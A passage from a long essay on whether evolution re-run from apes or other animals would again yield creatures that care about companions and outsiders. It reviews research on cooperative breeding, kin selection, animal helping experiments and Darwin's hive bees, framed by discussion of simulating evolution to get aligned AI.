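A lead of 16 points corresponds to about 3,000 times the support. Human children also fitted the pattern. Their score was 0.85 standard deviations from the line the researchers drew relating generosity to shared care in the other primates, which is within the ordinary scatter.

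Those figures look more decisive than the sample allows. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021) points out that the team tested only one group each from 11 of the 15 species, and groups can differ a great deal. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (2021), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave three groups of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a button that released juice from a distant fountain. The chimpanzees pushed it more when companions could drink than when nobody could, and one group gave juice significantly more often than the other two. After about a third of the pushes, the pusher went to the fountain too, so some may have wanted juice for themselves.

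The human sample consisted of three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. Verspeek and colleagues also cite exceptions in both directions, including experiments in which meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, which raise young cooperatively, failed to give, and others in which long-tailed macaques, which don't, were generous. Shared care is probably an important cause of unprompted giving but doesn't guarantee it.

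It may be hard for an ape to become intelligent without cooperative breeding, in which others help mothers raise their young. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger brains take longer to grow, so mothers have fewer offspring. Beyond some brain size, births can no longer keep up with deaths and the population dies out. For primates whose mothers get little help, the paper puts this limit at about 665 cubic centimetres. Female great apes have brains of 326 to 434 cubic centimetres, while women average 1,213. Helpers raise the limit because they allow a mother to wean one child early and have the next while the first still depends on adults.

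If this is right, re-runs of evolution that produce human-sized brains will nearly always produce shared care first, along with the motives that go with it. But the limit is an extrapolation, and a creature might become intelligent with a smaller, more efficient brain.

### Interdependent foraging

The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts more weight on how adults obtained food. In his account, human ancestors came to depend on foraging together, so each had a stake in the others' survival. Suppose a meal costs the giver *c* and benefits an injured partner by *b*. If the giver later recovers a fraction *s* of that benefit, because the partner can hunt again, giving pays when

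*s* × *b* > *c*

If giving away a meal loses the giver 1 unit of benefit and gains the partner 5, the giver comes out ahead when more than a fifth of the partner's gain is returned. Selection might then favour caring about partners directly, without calculating the return. As groups grew, people extended this concern to everyone who shared their customs.

Living foragers fit Tomasello's account well, since adults could not survive without extensive sharing in their band, according to Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues. But Burkart's team suspects that shared infant care came first, because sharing between adults readily evolves along with it. Cooperative hunting was also a poor explanation in the test of 15 species, although only chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys in that sample hunt together, and neither depends on hunting the way Tomasello's foragers depended on one another.

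Experiments on children raise a more serious difficulty for the idea that foraging together gave humans an inborn concern for partners that other apes lack. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a task in which the chooser could pick an option that also fed a partner. Five-year-olds did not favour that option, and seven-year-olds did so only when they got the better reward themselves. Chimpanzees behaved much like the older children, and only human adults were generous whether or not they got the better reward. If the concern were inborn and unique to humans, it should probably appear earlier and separate children from chimpanzees more clearly.

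In a re-run, this process would need an environment where creatures that foraged alone often failed to get enough food. They would keep helping one another after they no longer depended on each other only if they had evolved to care about their partners directly.

### Self-domestication

Humans may also have become less aggressive. Self-domestication is the idea that selection favoured tamer people, much as farmers favoured tamer cattle. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) summarises Brian Hare's version, which is based partly on traits that later humans share with domestic animals, including shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller differences between the sexes. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) proposes that this selection was more intense in *Homo sapiens* over the last 300,000 years than in other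 human species.

Reactive aggression, an emotional response to a threat, could have declined if people repeatedly joined forces against violent men. *Honor in the Wild* describes how self-control helped human ancestors work together to ostracise or execute bullies, who would then have left fewer children. But this requires planned violence, and according to the same source, humans became more capable of it. A re-run that repeated the process might therefore produce creatures that are calm with their companions but also very good at war.

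Wrangham reviews nine leading explanations for human tameness, so its cause is far from settled. It is also doubtful how much tameness contributes to kindness. Hare considers bonobos self-domesticated too, but the adults that Verspeek and colleagues tested gave nothing to their companions, which suggests that tolerance and generosity can evolve separately.

Selection for tameness looks more likely to recur from a comparison with bonobos than from one with other human species. Female bonobos keep males in check through alliances, so apes don't need language to control aggressive individuals. But if Wrangham is right that selection for tameness was weaker in other human species, large brains and group living were not enough to make it as strong as it was in Homo sapiens.

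### Competition between cultural groups

Shared care and foraging could explain why people help companions they know. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich think that cooperation among strangers needed competition between groups with different customs. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues set out the case in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*. Its starting point is that punishment can make almost any custom stable. If following a rule costs *c*, and anyone who breaks it faces a penalty *f* with probability *p*, a selfish person will obey when

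*p* × *f* > *c*

People who lose 2 points by following a rule will still follow it if breaking it carries a 30% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 3. The same calculation applies whether the rule requires them to share water or to attack every neighbour. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) explains that groups that have settled on cooperative customs then outcompete those that haven't.

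Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested whether people cooperate more readily with groups whose customs resemble their own, as they should if competition between cultures shaped cooperation. Among 759 people from nine clans in four herding societies in Kenya, cooperation declined as customs diverged. This supports the theory but gives little evidence that such competition would produce concern for everyone.

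Smith doubts that people simply adopt their group's rules, because people also judge those rules and reshape them to suit themselves. Barclay and Krupp (2016), in *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, accept that competition between cultures is plausible but deny that anyone has shown it to be the primary cause of any trait. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) go further and think that selection on individuals, together with intelligence, language and culture, leaves no obvious form of human cooperation unexplained.

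The process would probably recur in any re-run that produced many neighbouring groups with different, lasting customs. Which values it would favour is harder to predict, because conquest rewards loyalty and discipline, trade rewards fair dealing with foreigners, and the balance between conquest and trade could differ between re-runs.

### Which conditions would have to recur

The four accounts describe processes that are partly alternatives and partly successive steps. Either shared care or interdependent foraging might be enough to produce concern for others within a band. If each had an independent 50% chance of evolving, at least one would evolve in 75% of re-runs. If cooperation among strangers also required competition between cultures, with another independent 50% chance, it would evolve in 37.5% of re-runs. If it required all four processes, each with the same independent chance, it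 would evolve in about 6%.

The changes that led to humans are unlikely to have been independent. *The cooperative breeding perspective* (2016) treats shared care of the young and cultural competition as complementary explanations. Cultural competition explains recent changes in human societies but not why human ancestors, rather than other apes, became so cooperative, which shared care can explain. *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development* lists shared parenting among the proposed causes of self-domestication, along with a worsening climate and the colonisation of new territory. One early change could therefore have made several later ones more likely.

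The difficulty is that this early change, shared care of the young, rarely occurs. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* reports that helpers other than the parents feed and care for young in 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues give 15% to 25% for birds, so the count depends on the definition. Among primates, only humans and the family of marmosets and tamarins have extensive help of this kind. These percentages suggest that most lineages never evolve shared care, but they don't give the chance that a particular ape lineage would do so in six million years.

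Climate probably made shared care more likely in the human line. Early members of the genus *Homo* lived in dry savannah about two million years ago, where food varied greatly with the seasons. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues note that such fluctuations favour shared care in birds and mammals. In *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family*, Smaldino, Newson and colleagues (2013) built a computer model of individuals living in human-like groups and found that cooperative breeding increased in harsh environments. A simulator who kept Africa's climate would therefore preserve one of the pressures that changed the human line. The apes would still have to move into open country, and a population that stayed in the forest might remain much as it was.

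### Neanderthals as a natural re-run

Neanderthals and modern humans evolved separately for several hundred thousand years from an ancestor that already had a fairly large brain. Their separate evolution is the closest thing in nature to re-running the last part of human evolution, but it can't show whether an ape would evolve into such a large-brained ancestor in the first place. The two lineages also interbred later, so they were not fully independent.

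Most of the evidence about Neanderthal motives comes from Neanderthals who survived serious illness or injury. *The child who lived* describes a child with a severe inner ear disorder, probably associated with Down syndrome, who lived to at least six. The child would have needed continuous care, and the mother probably needed help to provide it. Some researchers think Neanderthals cared for injured adults because they expected help in return, but a severely disabled child had little chance of returning it.

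The case for compassion is still incomplete. Helpers may have been supporting the mother, who could repay them. *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal* also notes that ape mothers sometimes keep infants with congenital disorders alive for long periods. The Neanderthal child stands out because the care lasted so long and people other than the mother were probably involved.

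Injured adults are harder to interpret. The Neanderthal Shanidar 1 had a badly damaged right arm and impaired hearing, and another, Aubesier 11, had lost many teeth. *Why Care* explains that primatologists have repeatedly responded to such cases by pointing to wild primates that survived similar injuries without help, including animals that lost limbs in snares. But primates also care for one another, so the bones alone can't show whether these Neanderthals survived with or without help.

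Medical treatment isn't necessarily evidence of concern for others either. *Earliest evidence for invasive mitigation of dental caries by Neanderthals* leaves open whether Neanderthals practiced medicine deliberately or by instinct, as apes may do when they eat medicinal plants. Someone with a toothache also has reason to treat their own tooth even if they don't care about anyone else.

Even clear proof of compassion in Neanderthals would not show that it evolved twice, because they could have inherited it from the ancestor they shared with modern humans. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* cites Lorna Tilley's list of 38 archaeological cases of apparent care, the oldest from 1.77 million years ago, long before the two lineages separated. Tilley doubts that such care is a biological trait, because learning explains it at least as well.

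The comparison with Neanderthals is more useful for testing whether kindness depended on self-domestication. If Neanderthals looked after disabled companions without the intense selection for tameness that Wrangham describes, then this kind of concern didn't require that selection and would have depended on older changes, such as shared care. How Neanderthals treated strangers is much less clear, and self-domestication might have mattered more there.

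### Whether universal kindness depended on cultural history

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans needed a good deal of luck to develop concern for everyone. Their argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), begins with empathy. They suggest that human ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as models. Because imagining what others felt was not fully separate from their own feelings, seeing someone hurt could make the observer wince. A species that predicted others by a different method might understand their pain without sharing it.

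This part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument matters less if evolution restarts from the common ancestor. Its descendants would inherit ape brains, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the roots of empathy may be far older than primates. But they think empathy alone didn't lead people to treat all humans as equals.

Yudkowsky and Soares use slavery as their example, writing that it would be "ahistorical to deny" the part that Christian universalism played in ending most of it. Christians believed that God had made all people, which gave everyone equal standing before him. The same belief gave Christians a reason to convert distant peoples, so it may have spread partly because it produced missionaries. If another religion had succeeded instead, or if Christianity had been less interested in foreigners, abolition might have come later or not at all. They add that nobody yet knows whether a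 society can remain universalist for centuries without such a religion.

Christianity helped to end slavery, since religious campaigners led much of the British and American movement. It is harder to show that nothing else could have ended it. Christian societies kept slaves for well over a thousand years, and slaveholders quoted the Bible too, so belief in equal souls was not enough. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue revolted. Napoleon restored it in 1802, which shows that such gains could be reversed.

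Impartial teachings also arose in several places before Christianity. In China in the fifth century BCE, Mozi taught people to care about other families and states as they did about their own. Early Buddhist texts urged goodwill toward all living beings, and Stoic philosophers in Greece argued that all humans belong to one community because they share in reason. Early Christian writers drew on Stoic ideas, but the Chinese and Indian teachings had separate origins, so people seem to have invented impartial morality several times.

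Impartial ideas won acceptance less consistently than they arose. Mozi's school had largely disappeared by the first century BCE, and neither Buddhist nor Stoic teaching led to a lasting general abolition of slavery. All of these traditions arose among *Homo sapiens* in large Eurasian societies with cities, trade and writing, so they are evidence that human minds in such societies tend to produce impartial ideas. Creatures from a re-run would have different minds, and as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, they might react differently to every event in their history.

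The two authors don't claim that the human route was the only one. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about anyone unlike themselves. That figure covers aliens of any ancestry, so evolution restarted from an ape ancestor should produce such care more often.

### The range of reasonable answers

Nobody can calculate the odds from this evidence, but it limits what a careful reader could believe about re-runs that produce intelligent creatures. An optimist might expect concern for companions in nine out of ten of these re-runs and widespread concern for outsiders in about half. This optimist believes that large-brained apes need shared care and gives weight to how often humans have invented impartial morality. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues cite evidence from fossil teeth that early weaning, a sign of helpers, came before large brains. The most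 damaging discovery for the optimist would be teeth showing that large-brained human ancestors still weaned their young as late as other apes do.

Someone more cautious could agree about concern for companions but expect concern for outsiders in only one re-run out of five, because the ancestor's living descendants differ so much in how they treat neighbours. Evidence about relations between Neanderthal groups could change this estimate considerably. For example, if DNA showed that a disabled adult cared for by a Neanderthal band had come from elsewhere, concern for outsiders would seem less likely to be unique to modern humans.

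A pessimist might put the chance of concern for outsiders at a few percent, arguing that only one human species became tame and that impartial morality gained power through an unusual religious history. The best reason to raise that estimate would be evidence of a strong tradition of impartial morality in the Americas before 1492, since people there developed their ideas independently of Eurasian religions and philosophies.

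## Judging starting points among other mammals, birds and social insects

Chimpanzees and bonobos are so closely related to humans that all three could have inherited affection for companions from the same sociable ape, or it could be a trait that any social animal would evolve. More distant animals help to distinguish these explanations. The ancestors of rats separated from those of humans roughly 80 million years ago, those of parrots about 320 million years ago and those of ants more than 500 million years ago. If these animals also look after one another, and for similar reasons, evolution could start again far from the apes and still produce something like human morality.

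### What theory predicts for any social animal

An animal that spends food or time on others should leave fewer offspring than one that keeps everything, so natural selection seems at first to rule out costly help. The biologist William Hamilton found an exception in the 1960s. Relatives carry many of the same genes, so a gene for helping can spread through the relatives it benefits. As *Evolution of Cooperation* explains, selection favours helping a relative when *r* > *c*/*b*, or equivalently

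*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of surviving offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the recipient shares a particular gene with the helper because both inherited it from the same ancestor.

Suppose a female could give up two offspring so that her sister can raise three more. In mammals and birds, full sisters are related by 1/2, so the three extra offspring count as 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 of the helper's own. That is fewer than the two she gives up, so selection opposes the sacrifice. In ants and bees, a male develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so he gives every daughter the same genes. If a queen has mated with one male, her daughters share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from her, which makes *r* = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The three extra offspring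 then count as 2.25, and selection favours the sacrifice.

| Recipient | Relatedness to the helper | Offspring the recipient must gain for each one the helper gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sister in ants or bees, queen mated once | 3/4 | More than 1.3 |
| Full sister in mammals or birds | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Sister in bees, queen mated equally with 12 males | About 0.29 | More than 3.4 |
| Brother in ants or bees | 1/4 | More than 4 |
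| First cousin in mammals or birds | 1/8 | More than 8 |

The 3/4 relatedness between full sisters can't fully explain why ants and bees have sterile workers, as it once seemed to. Workers also raise brothers, and across equal numbers of brothers and sisters the average relatedness is 1/2, the same as for a worker's own offspring. Termites have sterile workers too, although they inherit genes the way mammals do. Strict monogamy seems to matter more. William Hughes and colleagues reported in 2008 that in all eight lineages of ants, bees and wasps they examined, the ancestral queens had probably each mated with a single male. A young insect in such a family is, on average, as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring, so staying to help is worthwhile even if it can raise siblings only slightly more efficiently than offspring.

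Unrelated animals can cooperate if the recipient later returns the favour, as Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Suppose that after each meeting two animals have a probability *w* of meeting again. If both help whenever the other helped last time, each gains *b* − *c* per meeting, over an average of 1 / (1 − *w*) meetings. A cheat who accepts help once and never returns it gains *b* and then nothing more. Helping does better when

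(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c* / *b*

If a helper loses 1 unit by helping and the recipient gains 5, any chance of meeting again above one in five is enough to sustain reciprocity. But a lone helper among cheats only loses, so reciprocity needs a few helpers to start, perhaps a family.

*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes three more mechanisms, from a list by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. Helpers may earn a reputation that brings them help from third parties, they may live in clusters where they mostly meet other helpers, or their groups may outcompete groups of cheats. The paper examines which of these mechanisms could operate among cells in a tumour, so at least some evidently don't require a mind.

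None of the formulas has a term for the helper's feelings, so a mother who loves her young and a worker ant that follows a smell can satisfy Hamilton's rule equally well. For an unrelated stranger whom the helper will never meet again, *r* and *w* are both zero. If nobody will hear about the rescue either, selection doesn't directly favour helping the stranger, so impartial concern has to arise as a side effect of something else.

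How likely that side effect is depends on the rule an animal follows. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a study of reindeer that nurse one another's calves, distinguishes the evolutionary benefit of helping from three such rules. An animal may help those who have helped it, prefer its relatives, or help anyone after someone has helped it. The last rule, generalised reciprocity, doesn't require the animal to remember who helped it. A newcomer would do badly in a herd that favoured only kin and much better in one that practised generalised reciprocity, even if helping had evolved for the same reason in both.

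### Darwin's hive bees

A century before these formulas, Darwin claimed in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect approached a human's. He explained this by the difference between lasting and passing desires. Suppose an animal leaves its post as a lookout because it is hungry. After it eats, the hunger is gone and hard to recall, but the animal is still attached to its companions. It therefore feels dissatisfied when it remembers what it did. Once it has language, its companions can also tell it how they expect it to act, and habit then strengthens its obedience.

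Darwin thought that consciences could differ in what they approved of. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers," and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees do kill drones, and Darwin supposed that selection had favoured this hatred between close relatives because it served the community. By his reasoning, a thoughtful worker who spared a brother on a passing impulse would later feel guilty.

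Modern work suggests that an intelligent bee might also consider it theft for a worker to have a child. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers usually eat them. Francis Ratnieks explained this in the 1980s with Hamilton's rule. When the queen has mated with many males, a worker is related by 1/4 to the queen's sons but only by about 0.15 to the average son of another worker.

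Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about what the example implied. Frances Power Cobbe thought that if people accepted his theory, it would destroy virtue, because morality would be only a local prejudice. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick expected a superior bee to find a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing baby girls, so intelligence did not guarantee mildness. In an April 1871 letter to the writer John Morley, Darwin maintained that the bees would still follow the principle of acting for the good of their whole community.

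Greg Priest, on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, reads the passage as predicting that every intelligent social species would develop a moral code, but that these codes would differ because each species lives in different surroundings. On this reading, the bees would have a sense of duty and some willingness to sacrifice themselves, as humans do, but could still build a future that humans would find horrifying. A successor species with a conscience might be harder to argue with than one without, because it would believe its killings were right.

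However, the passage is ambiguous about the cause. Lillehammer observes in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* that Darwin does not distinguish conditions outside the individual from those inside. Taken literally, the passage describes humans raised in hives, but a re-run of evolution from bees would also begin with their brains and inheritance. If the surroundings alone would make fratricide a duty, a designer could avoid this by choosing a different environment. But if the duty depends on inherited instincts, the starting point matters, and changing the environment may do little within a few generations.

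Darwin also leaves open whether the bees would keep their morality if they thought about it for long enough. Sidgwick believed that reason reveals some moral principles as plainly as the axioms of geometry, including that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view… of the Universe." Peter Singer has defended a similar position. If they are right, sufficiently thoughtful bees might discover this principle by reasoning, just as they might discover that there are infinitely many primes, and come to doubt the killing.

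Lillehammer raises several difficulties for this hope. Such principles may be too general to settle what the bees should do, since a bee could accept that everyone's good counts equally and still conclude that killing drones does the most good. The principles can conflict, as when an individual could benefit others only by sacrificing its own interests. Creatures with a different history might also have different moral concepts to reason with. Finally, a bee might accept the principle, see that it forbade killing drones, and still not want to stop.

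### Helping and comforting outside the primates

Darwin supported his case for animal sympathy with anecdotes, such as one about a blind pelican in Utah so fat that its companions must have fed it. He admitted that herds also drive out wounded members or gore them to death. Later researchers have tried to study helping in the laboratory, where they can change one condition at a time.

In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason tested pairs of rats that had shared a cage for two weeks. They left one rat free in an arena and shut the other in a narrow plastic tube with a door that opened only from outside. Over twelve daily sessions, 23 of the 30 free rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions where the tube was empty or held a toy, or where the other rat was not trapped. When the arena also contained a tube with five chocolate chips, the free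 rats opened both tubes and usually left some of the chips for the other rat, about one and a half on average.

The researchers concluded that the rats acted out of empathy, but a free rat might have wanted company instead. To rule this out, the researchers showed that rats kept opening the door when this released the trapped rat into a separate space. Alan Silberberg and colleagues replied in 2014 that those rats had already learned to associate the door with company. In their own version of the experiment, rats were slower to open the door when doing so did not bring the two together.

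A later experiment gives some support to a third possibility, that the trapped rat's distress upsets the free one. Rats that received midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, stopped freeing their companions but still opened a tube to get chocolate, so the drug had not made them unable or generally unwilling to open doors. A rat that helps in order to relieve its own distress is responding to another's suffering, as a person who winces does, but getting away from the noise might satisfy it equally well.

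The same laboratory also tested which strangers rats would help. Albino rats freed unfamiliar albino rats but not unfamiliar rats of a black-hooded strain. After living with one hooded rat for two weeks, they freed hooded strangers too. Pups raised from birth with the other strain later helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. Rats evidently don't inherit a fixed preference for which strains to help.

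Prairie voles are small North American rodents that form lasting pairs. James Burkett and colleagues (2016) separated voles that knew each other and gave one of them mild electric shocks. When they put the pair back together, the unharmed vole groomed its partner sooner and for longer than after a separation without shocks. Its stress hormones also rose to match its partner's. Voles gave this extra grooming to mates and siblings but not to strangers, and they stopped when the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that is also active when people see others in pain.

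Burkett's team describes the grooming as consolation, but the observer might also be grooming to calm itself, with the partner's comfort as a by-product. The team found no such response in meadow voles, which belong to the same genus but are promiscuous and more solitary. Closely related species can therefore differ in whether they console at all, just as chimpanzees and bonobos differ in how they treat their neighbours.

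Vampire bats can starve after two or three nights without blood, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate some for a hungry companion. To find out why, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson (2013) kept a captive group of related and unrelated bats and, over two years, withheld food from 20 of them, one at a time. The amount of food a bat had received from another was 8.5 times as good as relatedness at predicting how much it gave that bat. Of the pairs that shared, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if kinship made no difference. Donors also started most of the exchanges, so begging alone does not explain the sharing.

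These results fit the condition for reciprocity well, since the bats live for many years and meet every night. But they don't show that a bat expects repayment. It might feed a companion because past help has made it like that companion. When Carter and colleagues later housed strangers together, the bats first groomed each other, which takes little energy, and some went on to share blood. Strangers could become partners, but only gradually and one at a time.

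Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern (2020) tested two species of parrot that had learned to exchange metal tokens for food. Two birds sat in neighbouring compartments. Only one had tokens, and only the other could exchange them with the experimenter. Seven of eight African grey parrots passed tokens to their neighbour in their first trial, before they could know that the roles would later be reversed. They passed fewer when the neighbour could not exchange them. Six blue-headed macaws rarely passed any.

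This is good evidence that the greys took account of what the other bird could do, but eight captive birds from one facility are a small sample, and they may have learned earlier in life that generosity brings rewards. Lisa Horn and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison, giving eight species in the crow family a version of the board test that Burkart and colleagues had used on primates. They found more giving in species that raise their young cooperatively. Primates and crows, though separated by 320 million years of evolution, seem to have become generous under similar conditions.

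Rescuing a trapped companion doesn't by itself prove empathy. If it did, we would have to credit ants with empathy as readily as the rats. Elise Nowbahari and colleagues (2009) tied *Cataglyphis cursor* ants down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Their nestmates dug them out, pulled at their legs and bit the thread. The nestmates ignored ants from other colonies, and also ants from their own colony that the researchers had anaesthetised, which were presumably not calling for help.

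| Animal | Behaviour | Known recipients | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Opening a tube for a trapped rat | Cagemates and strangers of a familiar strain | Wanting company or relief from their own distress |
| Prairie voles | Grooming a shocked companion | Mates and siblings | Calming themselves |
| Vampire bats | Regurgitating blood | Relatives and established partners | Keeping a partner who will repay them |
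| Grey parrots | Passing tokens | Birds from the same captive group | Habits rewarded earlier in life |
| *Cataglyphis* ants | Digging out and untying | Nestmates | A fixed response to a chemical signal |

### The case for convergence

Most of this table fits the view of the commenter on Kwa's post who expected morality to emerge wherever agents meet repeatedly. Lineages as different as bats and parrots face the same problems of finding food, defending a home and surviving bad luck, and they have often solved them by helping one another. The commenter listed four dispositions that would make a powerful creature reasonably safe to live with: a preference for outcomes that benefit both sides, a dislike of cheating, treating others as one would want to be treated, and respect for weaker forms of life.

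Ordinary games of cooperation would most clearly favour the first two. A mouse can't reward a human for kindness or punish cruelty, so the commenter suggested a different game for the last. In each round, players could be either a human or an animal, and would have to act without knowing which they would be next. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea, the veil of ignorance, to work out fair rules for a society. A simulator could impose that condition, but no known animal has evolved under it.

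Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, applies the same reasoning to any intelligent social being, including artificial ones. She treats moral norms as a case of convergence, like the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins. She argues that a rule against killing members of one's own group is likely in any social species because groups without one tend to die out.

José María Gómez and colleagues (2016) collected causes of death for 1,024 species of mammals and found that other meerkats caused about 19% of meerkat deaths, the highest share for any species. Yet meerkats are among the most cooperative mammals. They guard, feed and teach one another's young, but a dominant female often kills the pups of subordinates so that the group will help raise her own. Cooperation can apparently persist alongside much killing, as long as the killing doesn't destroy the group.

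The same survey found that closely related species tend to have similar rates. Across all mammals, members of the same species caused about 0.3% of deaths, while the inferred rate for the ancestors of apes and humans was about 2%. Territorial and social species also had higher rates than solitary ones. Ancestry therefore predicts some of the variation, and way of life predicts some of the rest. By this measure, an ape would be a worse starting point for a re-run of evolution than the average mammal.

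Sekatskaya's claim also depends on cooperation remaining beneficial to everyone involved. To consider what might happen when it no longer is, she imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that removes all concern for babies. Parents who love their children would refuse the pill even for a large reward, because they care now about what they would do after taking it. A creature that had cooperated only because it benefited would not have that objection. So convergence on cooperative behaviour gives lasting protection only if the creatures have also converged on valuing one another, which the formulas for cooperation don't guarantee.

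### Early mammals as a starting point

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that many of the motives behind human morality are much older than apes. They divide human values informally into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that mammals have in common:

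- seeking, which drives exploration
- rage, directed at threats and rivals
- fear, which makes an animal freeze or flee
- lust, which drives courtship and mating
- care, especially for offspring
- panic or grief, the pain of separation from companions
- play, through which young animals form bonds and learn skills

These systems depend mainly on regions beneath the cortex, the outer part of the brain that is so large in humans. Sarma and Hay proposed them as initial assumptions for an AI that would learn human values by watching people. They did not discuss re-running evolution, but their division implies that if early mammals already had all seven systems, a re-run could start from a mammal that lived roughly 66 to 100 million years ago, or earlier. It would still need to evolve human-like cognition and culture.

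Care and grief are promising starting points for morality. An animal without them would have no reason to miss anyone, and reptiles, most of which leave their young to fend for themselves, may have much weaker versions. Some researchers, including the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, doubt that the brain has a separate circuit for each emotion, so the list of seven may oversimplify how the brain is organized. Even so, mammals clearly share many of the brain mechanisms behind these emotions.

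Mammals that share the same emotional systems still live very differently. Hamsters and prairie voles both have systems for care and rage, but adult hamsters attack one another on sight. Meadow voles don't console one another, and meerkat mothers kill their relatives' pups. Sarma and Hay themselves say that mammalian values are not the same as human values. The differences seem to depend on when each system becomes active and toward whom, which can change within a few million years.

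Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between human cultures may be more superficial than they appear. They compare these conflicts to two friends choosing a restaurant, one asking for Indian food and the other for Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit both. The values of two mammal species might be reconcilable in the same way, if both want safety, company and play. But a dominant meerkat's desire for her own pups to take all the milk does not stand in for some other desire that could be met without conflict.

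Parrots and crows raise a different doubt, about whether care requires a mammalian starting point. Their ancestors split from those of mammals long before typical mammals had the systems on Panksepp's list, but some of them help one another and raise young together. They either evolved these habits independently or built them on simpler systems that the common ancestor already had. Either way, early mammals are a convenient starting point because they already had most of what care requires, but they are probably not the only possible one.

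### Other ways to predict and trust companions

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that cooperation could evolve in many places but argue that kindness need not come with it. They trace empathy to ancestors who used their own brains as models of other people's. They think this shortcut evolved because those ancestors had to tell allies from rivals before they were clever enough to do so by explicit reasoning.

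They suspect that friendship, romantic love and love for family then blurred together into a more general goodwill. Friendship had helped the ancestors gain allies and romantic love had helped them find mates, but their unsophisticated brains handled these feelings with overlapping machinery. They think the order of events was crucial, because selection might have produced something more precise than goodwill if the ancestors had become skilled at calculation before they lived in larger groups.

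Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens that sense exactly how much ancestry they share with each individual, such as 50% or 12.5%, and adjust their help accordingly. The aliens form alliances with non-relatives only by explicit agreement. They could build cities and keep contracts without ever feeling sorry for a stranger. Yudkowsky and Soares add that intelligent creatures with the family structure of ants might need no general sense of friendship, since most of the creatures around them would be close kin.

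*Cataglyphis* ants carry out elaborate rescues of nestmates, which they recognise by chemical cues, but they don't help ants from other colonies. An intelligent species descended from ants could plausibly inherit this sharp boundary. However, relatedness within ant colonies varies, and some invasive ants tolerate one another across hundreds of kilometres because their colonies smell alike. By leading ants to mistake strangers for family, chemical recognition can extend peace to enormous numbers of them.

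The experiments on rodents suggest that the human tendency to share another's distress is less accidental than it may appear. The observing voles' stress hormones matched their partners', and an anti-anxiety drug stopped rats from rescuing, as we would expect if these animals partly share another's distress. If rats, voles and humans inherited this tendency from a common ancestor, a re-run of evolution from an early mammal would begin with it. The tendency need not have evolved to predict rivals. A mother who becomes upset when her pups are upset will attend to them sooner, which is useful even if she can predict nothing about them.

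Contracts between creatures without feelings may also be less stable than the example of the calculating aliens suggests. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as guilt make people better partners, because someone who would feel bad about cheating is trustworthy even when nobody could catch them. If others can detect such feelings, honest people get more offers of cooperation than people who only calculate. Selection could then favour guilt even in very clever creatures. But this depends on others being able to tell real guilt from fake, and it would favour loyalty to partners rather than concern for those who have nothing to offer.

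Neither argument gives a probability that a distant lineage would come to care about outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares did not base their figure of 1% for alien species on data or a model, and 10% or 0.1% would also be consistent with the experiments. The animal evidence suggests that the uncertainty is mainly about whether concern extends beyond the group. Help within the group has evolved many times, and shared distress may be common among mammals, but help for unfamiliar individuals is patchy and seems to depend on experience. No other species has a counterpart to the cultural teachings that extended human concern much further.

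### Elephants

In *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, Kwa relayed a guess that elephant values might be about half as good as human ones, but gave no evidence for it. The guess assumes a great deal about a distant lineage and probably draws on elephants' reputation for being gentle and loyal.

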